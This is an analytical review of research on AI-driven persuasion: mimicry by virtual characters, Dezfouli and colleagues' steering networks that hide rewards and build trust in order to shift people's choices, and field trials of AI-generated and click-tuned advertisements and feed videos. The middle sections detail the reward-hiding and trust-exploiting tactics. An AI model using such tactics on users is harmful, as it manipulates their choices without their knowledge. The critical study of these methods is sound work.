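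Later experiments have given much weaker support. Hale and Hamilton (2016), in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, had people take turns describing photographs with two virtual characters, only one of which copied their head and upper-body movements. In a first study of 50 people, average rapport was 0.69 with the copying character and 0.63 with the other, on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 1. Trust, perceived similarity and the smoothness of the conversation did not clearly differ between the two.

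Hale and Hamilton then ran a second study with 40 people, and published their analysis plan in advance. Copying had no clear effect on liking, rapport or trust. The study also measured behaviour in a virtual maze, where participants could approach the characters for advice on the route. Participants followed the advice about 63% of the time, whether or not the character had copied them. The researchers concluded that their first result may have been a false positive.

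Wicher, Farmer and Hamilton (2023), in *Cognitive mechanisms of being imitated*, counted seven published papers on mimicry by virtual humans. Three found positive effects, two found mixed effects and two found none. In one of the papers with mixed effects, being copied by a character made people trust it more in a route-planning task but not in an investment game.

Even the positive results may have an explanation other than mimicry. Aburumman, Gillies and colleagues found in *Nonverbal Communication in Virtual Reality* that people responded better to a character with naturalistic nodding. The character copied their nods but also produced other nods while they spoke, so they may have liked it because it seemed to listen. Wicher and colleagues describe another experiment, in which people lifted a hand or a foot to trigger a movement on a screen. Those who triggered a movement every time felt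 closer to other people and were more willing to help the researcher than those who triggered one only half the time. It made no difference whether the movement matched their own. A machine might therefore gain goodwill just by responding reliably.

These studies also exclude people who noticed the copying. Bailenson and Yee excluded 8 of 69 participants for this reason. In Hale and Hamilton's first study, 11 of 36 people noticed when the character copied them after one second, but 1 of 26 noticed when it waited three seconds. In the second study, also with a three-second delay, 8 of 48 noticed. Excluding these people makes sense in a study of unnoticed influence, but a company's customers would include them, and people tend to dislike an imitator they have caught.

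### Teaching one network to steer a model of people

Software can influence people's choices by controlling rewards, without using a face or a picture. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built a system that does this and tested it on three tasks.

In the simplest task, a person repeatedly chooses between a square on the left and a square on the right. After each choice, a smiling face means the choice earned a one-cent reward, and a sad face means it did not. The researchers pick one square in advance as the target, and the system tries to get people to choose it. The system must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it can't reward only the target. It assigns them before the person chooses and never changes the outcome afterwards.

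The method has three steps.

1. The researchers train a response model on the choices of 484 people who had done an ordinary version of the task. After each trial, the model updates a short list of numbers that summarises the person's history, and uses it to estimate the probability of each choice on the next trial.
2. A second network, the steering network, practises on the response model, which no longer changes. Before each trial it puts a reward on the left, on the right, on both or on neither. It scores a point whenever the response model chooses the target.
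3. The trained steering network meets new people. They make the choices, and the response model now only follows along, so that its summary of each person's history stays up to date. The steering network uses that summary to place the next rewards.

Training in the first step minimises

$$L = -\sum_n \sum_t \log \pi_t^n(a_t^n)$$

where *a* is the choice that person *n* made on trial *t*, and π is the probability that the model had given to it. A choice to which the model gave a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the total, while one it thought had a probability of only 0.1 adds 2.30. The model therefore improves by being less surprised.

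The steering network assigned rewards for 157 people, who chose the target square on 70% of trials even though both squares carried the same number of rewards. The response model used to train the network had chosen the target on 76.4% of trials, so it was slightly easier to steer than real people.

Dezfouli and colleagues also checked how much of the effect depended on tuning to people. They trained another steering network on Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error rule that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option. When this network steered the response model of human choices, the target option received only 58.1% of choices. That is about 8 percentage points above an even split, compared with about 26 for a schedule designed for people. This comparison used simulated people, but most experiments on tuned pictures lack this kind of baseline.

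### How to hide a reward

When the steering network predicts that the person will choose the target square, it puts rewards on the other square. These rewards count towards the required 25, but the person never sees them. In the invented sequence below, there are ten trials, the left square is the target, and each square must carry three rewards.

| Trial | Predicted chance of choosing left | Reward on left? | Reward on right? | Choice | Result |
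|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Yes | No | Left | Reward |
| 2 | 65% | Yes | No | Left | Reward |
| 3 | 80% | No | Yes | Left | Nothing |
| 4 | 75% | No | Yes | Left | Nothing |
| 5 | 60% | No | No | Right | Nothing |
| 6 | 85% | No | Yes | Left | Nothing |
| 7 | 65% | Yes | No | Left | Reward |
| 8 | 80% | No | No | Left | Nothing |
| 9 | 65% | No | No | Right | Nothing |
| 10 | 80% | No | No | Left | Nothing |

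The first two rewards get the person used to choosing left. On trials 3 and 4 the network uses up two of the right square's rewards while the person is still choosing left. After these two disappointments the person tries the right square, finds nothing and goes back. The network has learned to predict this return, so it places the last reward for the right square on trial 6. A reward on the left in trial 7 keeps the person there. In the person's experience, the left square has produced a reward on three of eight attempts and the right square on neither of two.

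Dezfouli and colleagues found all of these tactics in simulations of their system. After the first few rewards for choosing the target, the system also spaced out the rest, because occasional rewards kept people choosing the target almost as well as constant ones and left more rewards for later.

Each hidden reward relies on a prediction that may be wrong. In the example, the chance that the person misses all three rewards on the right is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.85, or about 51%. On average, they would find 0.6 of the three rewards on the right and 1.8 of the three on the left. The network can get some predictions wrong because it needs only a consistent difference between the two sides over 100 trials.

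The steering did not necessarily cost people money. Someone who ignored the feedback and always chose the target would earn 25 cents, and so would someone who always chose the other square. The task therefore mostly isolates influence over a preference. However, people had little to lose by coming to favour one side, and they might have been more careful if more money had been at stake.

### Inducing mistakes and building trust

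In the second task, people saw a shape on each of 350 trials. They had to press the space bar for the common shape, which appeared on 90% of trials, and hold back for the rare one. The steering network could change only the order of the shapes. It had no information about the individual, so its ordering relied on tendencies that people share.

When the network set the order of the shapes, 139 people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. That is 23% more errors, but only about 6 extra in every 1,000 trials. People tend to make more errors as the task goes on, so the network put more of the rare shapes near the end, but not all of them, because a cluster would have kept people alert. Dezfouli and colleagues analysed only people who made fewer than 32 errors, so the result doesn't cover the least attentive. The order of the shapes made people worse at what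 they were already trying to do, but didn't change what they wanted.

The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, the person received 20 units and invested some amount *I*. The experimenter tripled it, and the steering network, acting as trustee, returned a share *r* of the tripled amount. The person ended the round with 20 − *I* + 3*rI*, and the trustee with 3(1 − *r*)*I*. The person gained from investing only if *r* was more than a third.

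Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded 232 people's responses to random repayments. People generally invested more after a generous repayment, and the response model learned this pattern. They then trained one steering network, playing the trustee, to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people. The network began with high repayments and later cut them sharply. In the early rounds it returned up to 75% even to people who had invested very little, and in the last round it returned nothing. If someone invests all 20 units, the amount is tripled to 60. A 75% repayment leaves the investor with 45 and the trustee with 15, while no repayment leaves the investor with 0 and the trustee with 60. The network earned significantly more than a trustee who repaid at random.

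Another network, tested on 155 people, had the goal of equal earnings. Setting the two totals equal gives

$$r = \frac{2}{3} - \frac{10}{3I}$$

If a person invests 10 units, the fair repayment is a third, which leaves both sides with 20. The network returned about 30% in that situation. If the investment is below 5, the formula gives a negative share, so no repayment can make the round fair. The network therefore also had to build trust with generous early repayments until people invested enough for it to even out the totals, and it did reduce the gap in earnings. The two networks used much the same methods for opposite goals, so accounts of manipulation that consider the influencer's aims would judge them differently.

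### Who is easiest to steer

An average of 70% could mean that everyone shifted somewhat or that some people shifted a lot. *Attractor Inversion*, which George, Iyer and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, looks into this by modelling the two-square and space-bar tasks with much smaller networks. Each network's memory is only four numbers, so it is possible to map how the network behaves.

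The map is built around fixed points. Imagine a person who chooses the left square and gets nothing, again and again. The model's estimate of their preference moves after each trial and eventually settles at one value, the fixed point. George and colleagues express it as log odds:

$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An *L* of 0 means that the probability *p* of choosing the same square again is 50%. The fixed point for unrewarded choices was −0.24 under ordinary rewards (a *p* of 44%) and +1.11 under steering (75%). Repeated disappointment normally makes people slightly inclined to switch squares, but steered people came to favour choosing the same one again.

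Fixed points can exaggerate how much people's behaviour changed. In the space-bar task, the fixed point for the rare shape moved from −2.81 to +1.32. Read as log odds, these values mean that the probability of wrongly pressing the bar rose from 6% to 79%, yet people in the original experiment made only about two extra errors in 350 trials. The fixed point describes behaviour under an endless run of rare shapes, which nobody in the experiment saw.

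George and colleagues also report that a person's fixed point before steering predicted how susceptible they would be, with a correlation of −0.60. They classed 36% of subjects as resistant, and these people had started out close to indifferent between the options. Their resistance makes sense, since rewards can do little to steer someone whose choices hardly depend on them. If the resistant 36% chose evenly in the original experiment, the others must have chosen the target about 81% of the time to produce the average of 70%.

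The correlation may exaggerate how predictable people are. If George and colleagues measured susceptibility as the change from the starting value, part of the correlation is automatic, because people who start low have further to rise. Even if starting and final values were equally spread out and unrelated, the correlation between the starting value and the change would be −0.71. A correlation of −0.60 could mean mainly that steering brought people to similar final values wherever they had started.

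George and colleagues use this work to design an audit for systems that control rewards. An auditor fits one of the small networks to each user's behaviour log, finds the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flags users whose values drift outside the range that is normal without steering.

The idea is attractive because it requires only behaviour logs, not access to the company's software. But it depends on knowing what is normal, which may be hard if nearly everyone already uses systems that tune their rewards. It would also produce false alarms. An auditor who flags the most extreme 1% of the normal range will flag 100,000 users of a service with 10 million, even if the service steers no one. A share well above 1% would be evidence of steering, but it would not show which of the flagged users the company had steered. People's habits also change for innocent reasons, such as a new job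 or a baby. And a company could use the same measurements to find the people who are easiest to steer.

### Bypassed deliberation or rigged evidence

It is debatable whether the steering in the two-square task bypassed anyone's deliberation. Every reward people saw was real. In the invented sequence above, left paid on three of eight attempts and right on neither of two. A statistician who started by treating all payoff rates as equally likely would now estimate 40% for left and 25% for right, and would also prefer left. The statistician would be wrong to assume that the software placed the rewards independently of its predictions of the person's choices, but few people would think to question that assumption. One can therefore argue that people deliberated properly about a biased sample.

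The evidence alone may have misled people, even though the steering network trained on them got a Q-learner to choose the target only 55.2% of the time. A Q-learner also estimates the reward from each option, so one might expect the same evidence to mislead it. But the network hides rewards by predicting choices, and a response model of people presumably predicts a Q-learner's choices badly. The Q-learner would then have had better evidence than people did, because it would have found more of the hidden rewards.

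Some of the tactics rely on habit. Some people try the unwanted square once, find nothing and go straight back to the target. They have learned very little from a single attempt, and the network exploits their return. This is a weakness in how people gather evidence, even if they draw reasonable conclusions from what they have.

The trust game is better described as rigging the evidence, because a record of generous repayments is a good reason to trust someone, and con artists have long exploited that. The space-bar task is closer to bypassing people's reasoning, since they press or hold back too quickly to think it over.

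Dezfouli and colleagues recorded people's choices, which don't show what people believed. A follow-up could ask participants after the last trial how often each square had given a reward. Those who thought the target had done so more often were probably reasoning from what they had seen. If participants mostly chose the target but thought the squares were equal, that would be better evidence that the rewards had bypassed their reasoning.

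Researchers could also warn half the participants that software was hiding rewards where it predicted they would not look. In the experiment with 7-Up and Nestea, a warning protected people from a subliminal brand name. Here it would also suggest the simple defence of tossing a coin to choose a square, because no schedule can systematically hide one square's rewards from someone who chooses that way.

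## Field experiments in advertising

Advertisers routinely run A/B tests of their pictures on visitors who do not know they are taking part. Because these visitors are not trying to guess what a researcher hopes to find, they behave more naturally than laboratory volunteers, but the advertiser usually learns only whether they clicked. Three such trials have compared AI-made pictures with human work. Two tested generated pictures, and the third tested a complete tuning loop.

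### The best AI banner and one stock photograph

Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2025), in *The power of generative marketing*, used 2,400 human-made marketing images as input for seven image generators, which produced 10,320 new ones. Across 254,400 ratings by people, the generated images could surpass the human-made ones in quality, realism and aesthetics. When freelancers and the generators received the same creative brief, the best AI images also did well on creativity and on following the brief.

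In a field study, researchers placed banner advertisements online and recorded more than 173,000 views. AI-generated banners had a click-through rate up to 50% higher than that of a human-made image. The 50% figure compares one AI banner with one professional stock photograph, according to the Technical University of Munich's *The Power of Generative AI in Visual Marketing* (2024).

"Up to" means that the figure is for the most successful AI banner, and the best of several candidates usually owes part of its lead to luck. If seven AI banners and one photograph shared the views equally, and all eight had the same true click-through rate of 0.5%, each would get about 108 clicks, give or take 10. The AI banner with the most clicks would get about 122 on average, so it would seem to beat the photograph by 13% without being any better. That much luck would not produce a 50% lead, but it could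 inflate a smaller real one.

Using only one image is a bigger problem, because a single photograph can't represent everything photographers produce. Two of the three researchers, Exner and Hartmann, later made this point with colleagues in *AI in disguise* (2025). They argue that pictures vary so much in quality that either the AI image or the photograph can win a test, depending on which pair a researcher chooses.

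*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) reports a field test of advertisements made by teams, some of which included an AI agent. People's ratings of how likely they were to click on an advertisement did not predict its click-through rate, its cost per click or how long people viewed it. Working with AI raised clicks by about 1% through better text, but not measurably through better images.

The study by Hartmann and colleagues gives stronger evidence about cost. An image from the generator DALL-E 3 cost $0.04 and one from a freelance designer cost $100, so $100 would buy 2,500 generated images. A seller can therefore afford far more candidate images, even if they are no better on average.

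### Made by AI, or only edited by it

NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* summarises a second trial, in which Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri, Panagiotis Adamopoulos and Anindya Ghose compared advertisements made by human experts with AI-edited versions of them and with entirely AI-made ones. According to their abstract in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), the entirely AI-made advertisements drew up to 19% more clicks than the human-made ones. The edited advertisements showed no significant improvement.

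MBI Deep Dives' *Digital Advertising's "Bitter Lesson" Moment*, an investor newsletter, describes the study's design. The human-made advertisements were real ones that a beauty retailer had used in the past. The researchers used AI tools to edit some advertisements, adding faces, nature scenes or artistic filters while keeping the original layout, and to create others from a written prompt. In a laboratory experiment, nearly 700 people rated the advertisements and said how likely they were to buy the products. The researchers then paid for a four-month Google campaign for cosmetics brands, which received 105,999 views according to Dataiads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*.

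That is a small number for measuring clicks. If each version got about 10,000 views and 4% of views ended in a click, a 19% gain would mean 476 clicks instead of 400, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere between 4% and 36%. However, the field result agreed with earlier evidence from laboratory experiments and existing data. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness*, Lee, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) found that AI-made advertisements beat the experts' work but AI-edited ones did not.

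The researchers attribute the difference to constraints on the AI. According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, participants found the edited pictures less realistic, which lowered their stated intention to buy. The entirely AI-made pictures were easier to take in at a glance and engaged people's emotions more.

The edited advertisements at JD.com, however, drew nearly 7% more clicks than the originals. A campaign with about 400 clicks per version could easily miss a gain of that size. Zhang and colleagues agree that constraints matter, since they criticise systems that generate only a background and leave the product fixed.

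Clicks rose by about another 15% when the AI also redesigned the product's packaging. This doesn't clearly show that the advertisement was better, because a shopper who likes the new bottle may have a good reason to click. If the shop still sells the old bottle, the picture has given that shopper false information.

### A tuning loop on Instagram

In *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura describe a trial for an outdoor-activities company. Unlike the two trials above, this one involved selecting pictures by their predicted effect on clicks. Daviet and Nishimura wanted background landscapes that would get people to click and that the company would be willing to use.

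Their system represents each landscape by 304 numbers. Of these, 48 describe its layout, meaning which areas are sky, trees, water or mountain, and 256 describe its style. Daviet and Nishimura (2026, *Online Appendix*) trained the layout generator on 135,719 landscape pictures. One response model uses the 304 numbers to predict whether the company's managers would accept the picture, and another uses them to predict its click-through rate.

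The company tested its pictures in batches over time, so a good week could make an ordinary picture look effective. The click model therefore has a separate adjustment for each batch:

$$\hat{c}(x,t) = 10\% \times \sigma\big(f(x) + s_t\big), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

Here *x* is the picture, *f(x)* is its score and *sₜ* is the adjustment for batch *t*. The function σ keeps the prediction between 0 and 10%. A picture with a score of −2.5 has a predicted click-through rate of 0.76% in a week with no adjustment, and 1.19% in a busy week with an adjustment of 0.5. The adjustment can therefore account for the extra clicks without a higher score for the mountains.

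The loop works as follows.

1. The software keeps 128 versions of each response model, all reasonably consistent with the results so far. It searches for the picture that each version considers best.
2. If the 128 favourites are similar, the software has a good idea of what works. If they are scattered, it does not, and it looks for a batch of new pictures whose results would tell it the most.
3. Managers judge the pictures for brand fit, and Instagram users see them in advertisements.
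4. The software gives more weight to the versions that predicted the results well, discards poor ones and adjusts the rest.
5. The cycle repeats, for nine rounds in all.

For example, a picture might get 38 clicks from 4,000 views after one version of the click model predicted a rate of 1.0%, or 40 clicks, and another predicted 0.6%, or 24 clicks. The result is about 31 times as probable under the first version as under the second, so the first version's weight grows by that factor relative to the second's.

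The choice of batch in step 2 is the most unusual part. For any candidate batch *B*, the software simulates the result that each of the 128 versions would expect, and calculates

$$G(B) = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{h=1}^{128} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x^{*} \mid D, y_h)\,\|\,p(x^{*} \mid D)\big)$$

*D* is the data so far, *yₕ* is the result that version *h* predicts, and *p(x\*)* is the software's current estimate of where the best picture lies. *D*ₖₗ measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. *G* is therefore how much, on average, the results would change *p(x\*)*, and the software tests the batch with the highest *G*.

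The hypothetical lemonade seller always shows shoppers the twenty highest-scoring pictures, which wastes views if the response model overrates them. Daviet and Nishimura's system uses its early views to find out where the model is wrong. For the final campaign, it selects each picture with a chance proportional to the probability that it is the best, which also avoids relying on a single prediction.

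Over the nine rounds, the search for layouts narrowed to one region of the possible landscapes, while the search for styles stayed broad. Most of the pictures with the highest predicted click-through rates were not the ones managers were most likely to accept, so a loop that maximised clicks alone would have produced many pictures the company did not want. The managers' approval protected the brand but not necessarily the viewer, because a generated picture of a beautiful lake can suit a company even if the company has no such lake for people to visit.

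INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) reports the comparison's results. The last column shows the averages as clicks.

| Pictures | Average click-through rate | Standard deviation | Clicks per 100,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for clicks and brand fit | 0.98% | 0.26% | 980 |
| AI, optimised for looks only | 0.78% | 0.41% | 780 |
| Professional designer | 0.65% | 0.31% | 650 |

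The tuned pictures drew 330 more clicks per 100,000 views than the designer's, a relative gain of 51%. They beat the designer's batch in 99.59% of statistical samples, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This is one of the few trials in which the effect of tuning can be separated from the effect of using AI-generated pictures. As the middle row shows, AI pictures optimised only for looks account for 130 of the 330 extra clicks, which leaves about 200 for tuning for clicks and brand fit.

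A single designer is still a limited basis for comparison. The designer's pictures varied a great deal. If their click-through rates follow a bell curve, the average rate was at least 50% higher than the rates of about a quarter of the pictures, though some of that variation is noise in the click counts. The 50% lead over one stock photograph in Hartmann's trial is therefore within the range of differences between professional pictures.

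The company ran a follow-up 18 months later, during an important booking season, without retraining the system. The AI pictures had a click-through rate of 3.38%, compared with 3.24% for the company's current human-designed campaign. The relative gain had fallen from 51% to 4%, though INFORMS presents the result as confirmation that what the system had learned was durable. Reliably detecting such a small difference would take around 250,000 views of each campaign. The human campaign was also new, so the gap may have narrowed because the designers improved, because tastes changed, or because the choice of picture matters less to people who are already planning a holiday.

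### Who sees the advertisement

Advertising platforms use software that learns who responds to each advertisement and shows it to similar people rather than at random, so two pictures in the same campaign can reach different audiences.

Suppose that 2% of students and 0.5% of other people click on an ad, whichever of two pictures of lemonade it shows. If the platform shows the first picture to an audience that is 60% students and the second to an audience that is 40% students, their click-through rates will be 1.4% and 1.1%. The first picture will appear 27% better, although it has no greater effect on anyone.

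Exner and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not fully separate the effect of pictures from that of targeting. They argue that advertisers care about the combined effect, which is fair, but someone studying influence wants to know the picture's effect alone. They also consider targeting a smaller problem on Taboola, the advertising platform they studied, than on platforms such as Meta, which has more data about its users. To measure the picture's effect alone, an experimenter would have to assign people to pictures at random and stop the platform from changing the assignment.

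The Taboola study at least avoids relying on one pair of pictures. It covers 4,633 advertisements by 202 advertisers, after the platform released a free image generator in 2023. Overall, the click-through rate was 0.76% for AI images and 0.65% for human-made ones. But advertisers who use AI may differ from those who don't, so Exner and colleagues compared AI images only with human-made ones from the same campaign that started on the same day. They found no clear difference. The estimate is compatible with a range from about 19% fewer clicks for the AI images to 6% more, which makes a large average advantage unlikely.

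The generator was Stable Diffusion 2, which is now very old, and advertisers picked from its output by eye. The effect also seems to depend on how good the advertiser's human-made images already were. Some advertisers profit by buying clicks cheaply and showing those visitors more profitable advertisements. These businesses already test their pictures heavily, and they got fewer clicks when they switched to AI images. Small and inexperienced advertisers benefited more.

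### Suspicion and labels

Exner and colleagues also asked five people to judge whether each image was AI-made. The raters classed 47% of the AI images as likely or definitely human-made. An AI image that looked definitely human-made got about a third more clicks than a comparable human-made image. One that looked definitely AI-made got about a fifth fewer clicks than a human-made image that looked equally artificial. *AI in disguise*, a later set of slides by Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues, reports the same pattern.

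None of these advertisements were labelled, so viewers who reacted to an image's origin must have guessed it, perhaps without thinking about it. But a picture that looks artificial may simply be a worse picture, and viewers may have reacted to that instead. The researchers adjusted for 18 visual features, such as colour and sharpness, but no list captures everything that makes a picture look wrong. People's guesses were also unreliable, because they took large faces as a sign of human work when large faces tended to be more common in the generated images.

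Labels give better evidence because an experimenter can add one without changing the picture. In the Google campaign, disclosing the use of AI cut the click-through rate by up to 31.5%, compared with unlabelled human advertisements according to The Decoder. On that reading, for every 100 clicks on a human advertisement, an unlabelled AI one would get up to 119 and a labelled one about 69, so the label would remove about 42% of the AI advertisement's clicks. If the 31.5% is instead a drop from unlabelled AI advertisements, the labelled one would get about 82. On either reading, labelled AI advertisements would get fewer clicks than human ones.

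The drop is larger than the one Marini and colleagues found in ratings of attractive bodies, where pictures described as AI-generated kept over 80% of their effect. Rating a body and clicking on an advertisement differ in many ways, but it seems relevant that people can enjoy looking at a picture whatever its origin, but need it to be accurate when they are thinking of buying a face cream.

The drop in clicks suggests that people's beliefs about a picture still affect their response. If these pictures worked entirely by bypassing deliberation, knowing where they came from should make no difference. In the laboratory, Lee's team found that people rated identical images lower when they knew that AI had made them. This supports the same interpretation and makes it less likely that the label reduced clicks only by cluttering the design.

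The drop in clicks doesn't show that people weighed reasons. One shopper might deliberate and decide that a generated picture is weak evidence about the real product. Another might feel a quick distaste at the word "AI" and scroll on without considering the product. Both would lower the click-through rate by the same amount. The labeled ads also kept well over half their clicks, because people did not notice the label, did not care about it, or were drawn to the picture anyway.

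The label also showed only that AI had been involved. Viewers of a tuned picture could read it without learning that software had chosen the picture because it was likely to make them click. They would learn this from a label such as "selected from 1,000 versions for its effect on clicks". That label could also be used on a photograph, and it might affect clicks quite differently from the AI label. A rule that requires labels only on AI content may put people off harmless generated pictures while leaving tuned photographs unmarked.

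### What a click leaves out

All three trials measured clicks, and a click is a single, very small choice. The 330 extra clicks in the Instagram trial could mean that more people wanted a day outdoors, or that an unusual mountain made them curious. If 2% of people who click go on to book, the extra clicks would bring the company about seven more bookings per 100,000 views, but they would bring none if all the extra visitors were merely curious.

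In the campaigns that aimed for purchases, Exner and colleagues found no significant effect of AI images on the share of clicks that led to a purchase. They concluded that AI images can raise clicks without reducing purchases. The data are too weak for much confidence either way, since they are compatible with both a 5% fall and a 46% rise.

Purchases are rare, so effects on them are hard to measure. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), which covers generative AI in online retail generally, includes a comparison with 714,872 observations. Sales were about 4% lower with the AI feature, but the margin of error was around 10 percentage points either way. A trial of two lemonade pictures would usually have far fewer observations.

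*Creative4U* (2025) reports month-long tests of a model that selects the most promising advertising pictures for a product on Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform. Compared with an existing selection method, the model raised the click-through rate by 2.4% and the conversion rate by 0.96%. If the conversion rate is the share of clicks that end in a purchase, as it usually is, purchases per view rose by about 3.4%, and the additional visitors were at least as likely to buy as the others. When Taobao's own ranking software also influenced which pictures people saw, the gains shrank to 1.32% and 0.35%.

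These effects are on real purchases, but they are small and come from choosing pictures, not generating them. They also do not show whether buyers were happy with what they bought. A shop could learn something about regret by comparing returns, complaints and repeat orders between the groups that saw different pictures. The comparison would still be incomplete, because many people keep a disappointing lipstick, and people may be quite satisfied if the advertisements have changed their tastes.

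It is even harder to tell from behaviour whether a picture bypassed deliberation. An advertiser could test this by varying the facts as well as the picture. Suppose an ad showing a wet bottle sells more drinks at the normal price than one showing a dry bottle. If the difference disappears when the price doubles, shoppers are presumably still weighing the price against their thirst. If the wet bottle attracts just as many extra buyers at the higher price, or after people read that the drink arrives warm, the picture has probably made them less sensitive to reasons they would normally care about. Click-through rates can't distinguish these cases, because most people click before seeing the price or details.

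Researchers are also changing what these systems optimise for. The University of Hamburg's *New Paper in the Journal of Marketing* (2025) describes image generators trained for goals such as attention or interest in buying, whose advertisements often outperformed traditional ones. Other teams have begun to tailor pictures to their viewers. *One Size, Many Fits* (2026) criticises systems that maximise the average click-through rate across all users, and instead trains a generator on the preferences of different groups. *Design Your Ad* (2026) goes further, using a dataset that pairs advertisements with individual users' past behaviour.

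The JD.com system of Chen and colleagues did not take this step from the average customer to a particular person. *Design Your Ad* scores its generated pictures partly by image similarity, which can show that a picture resembles what someone has responded to before but not that it influences them more. To measure that influence, a platform could show each user either the picture tailored to them or one tailored to somebody else, and compare what the two groups buy and return.

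## Observation and surveys of AI-made images and video in feeds

Videos in a social media feed can become better at holding attention without anyone planning it, whereas an advertiser who wants to tune a picture has to set up a test and pay for the views. Many people post videos, the platform's ranking software gives more views to those that hold attention, and other people copy the most viewed ones. Researchers outside the platforms can rarely change the ranking, so most of the evidence comes from counting what appears in feeds, reading comments and asking viewers about their habits.

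### Tuning by ranking and copying

According to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, YouTube says its recommendations consider whether people choose to watch a video, how they engage with it and how satisfied they are afterwards. TikTok says it uses likes, shares, comments and whether people finish or skip a video, with watch time usually counting for more than the other signals. Someone who never presses "like" on an AI-made video can therefore still get more of them by watching. Video makers can use AI to turn one idea into dozens or hundreds of variants with different settings, dialogue or characters, and repeat whichever does best.

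An invented example shows how one round might work.

1. Makers post 100 generated clips of a dog driving a bus. The platform shows each clip to 1,000 people, who watch for 10 seconds on average.
2. The five best clips hold people for 14 seconds on average. The platform raises each of these to 100,000 views and stops showing the other 95.
3. Makers notice which clips took off and generate 100 new ones like them. The copies keep half of the winners' advantage.

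If *m* is the average watch time of all the clips, *w* is the winners' average and *h* is the share of the advantage that copies keep, the next batch averages

$$m_{\text{next}} = m + h(w - m) = 10 + 0.5 \times (14 - 10) = 12 \text{ seconds}$$

Ranking affects viewers even before anyone copies the winning clips. The average clip holds people for 10 seconds, but the five winners get 500,000 of the 595,000 views, so the average view in the first round lasts 13.3 seconds. If the clips in the second round vary as much as those in the first, the average view rises to 15.3 seconds. Ranking accounts for 3.3 seconds of the 5.3-second increase and copying for the other 2.

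Human-made clips can go through the same loop, but generation makes variants cheaper to produce. Adding more variants has diminishing returns. If watch times follow a bell curve and makers post 1,000 clips instead of 100, with five winners in each case, the winners' lead over the average grows from 4 seconds to about 5.7, an increase of only about 40% for ten times as many clips.

Makers want views, but they don't need to know why a clip gets them. If clips of dogs in hats hold people's attention longer, those clips will spread, just as A/B testing can produce a deceptive web page its owner never asked for. Watch time also has the weakness Brown pointed out, since people may linger on a video because they hate it.

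Some real channels look like products of this loop. Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* describes Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian YouTube channel with more than 500 videos, mostly of a realistic monkey in human situations and many of them variations on the same set-up. The channel had 2.07 billion views, which at average advertising rates would earn about $4.25 million a year. Max Read, a journalist cited by The Decoder, says that most makers of such videos live in middle-income countries, where YouTube can pay more than typical wages. That explains why people would copy a successful formula, but it doesn't show whether the later monkey videos hold viewers longer than the first ones did. To find out, researchers would need the watch times of successive versions, which platforms and makers have.

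### How much of a feed is AI-made

Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, also tested what a new user sees, publishing the results with data from October 2025. It opened a YouTube account and went through the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. It classed 104 of them (21%) as AI-generated and 165 (33%) as "brainrot", which it defines as compulsive, nonsensical, low-quality video that seems to corrode the viewer's mind. The two categories overlap, so the percentages cannot be added together. Because the definition of brainrot includes a bad effect on viewers, the count cannot be evidence of that effect.

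Kapwing gives no rule for deciding whether a video is AI-generated and does not report whether two people classified the videos independently. It may therefore have counted convincing generated videos as real, or heavily edited real videos as generated. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject. It complains in its report that such videos make it hard for talented creators to get noticed, and those creators are presumably potential customers.

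The margin of error for 21% of 500 videos, about 4 percentage points either way, assumes that the videos are independent. Videos in a feed are not, because the software responds to what the viewer does. The first 16 Shorts included no AI-generated or brainrot videos. If each video had a 33% chance of being brainrot throughout the session, a run of 16 without any would happen about once in 600 attempts. The mix probably changed as the test went on, possibly because the tester paused on odd videos to classify them and the software recorded the pauses as interest.

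A high share could also just mean that people upload a lot of AI videos. Kapwing acknowledges that only Google can say whether its ranking favours them. The 21% of videos that are AI-made also may not take up 21% of viewing time. If people skip AI videos after 3 seconds and watch the others for 15, AI videos would take up only about 5% of their viewing time.

In 2024, Ricker and colleagues found that about 0.05% of Twitter profile photos were AI-generated, according to Miskolczi's *The illusion of reality*. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How Spammers, Scammers and Creators Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook* reports that images from the pages it studied drew hundreds of millions of interactions, and that Facebook showed some of them to people who did not follow those pages. The researchers chose pages that post such images, so the total does not show what share of an ordinary feed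 they make up. Researchers could estimate that share better by recording the feeds of a random sample of users, including how long they watched each item, and having two people classify the items separately.

### Comments under AI images on Facebook

In a study in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Miskolczi looked at how people respond to AI images on Facebook, such as nostalgic village scenes and lonely old people. Miskolczi refreshed a Facebook feed until a suspicious image appeared. It showed a doctor, with a caption complaining that nobody had wished the doctor a happy birthday. Miskolczi then searched for the words "birthday", "no one" and "wish" to find similar pages, chose pages on varied themes, and stopped at 12, when no new types of image were appearing.

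An image counted as AI-generated if it had at least two of eight kinds of flaw, such as extra fingers or floating objects, and an online detector gave it at least a 60% chance of being AI-generated. This left 146 images. Miskolczi collected 11,547 comments on them and removed those that seemed to come from bots or made no sense, keeping 8,922.

Old couples celebrating anniversaries appeared in 14% of the images, and the "good old days" of rural life in 11.5%. Children whose birthdays everyone had forgotten appeared in only about 1%. Miskolczi found that this theme drew less engagement or more scepticism than the others, so, though memorable, it is a poor example of successful Facebook images.

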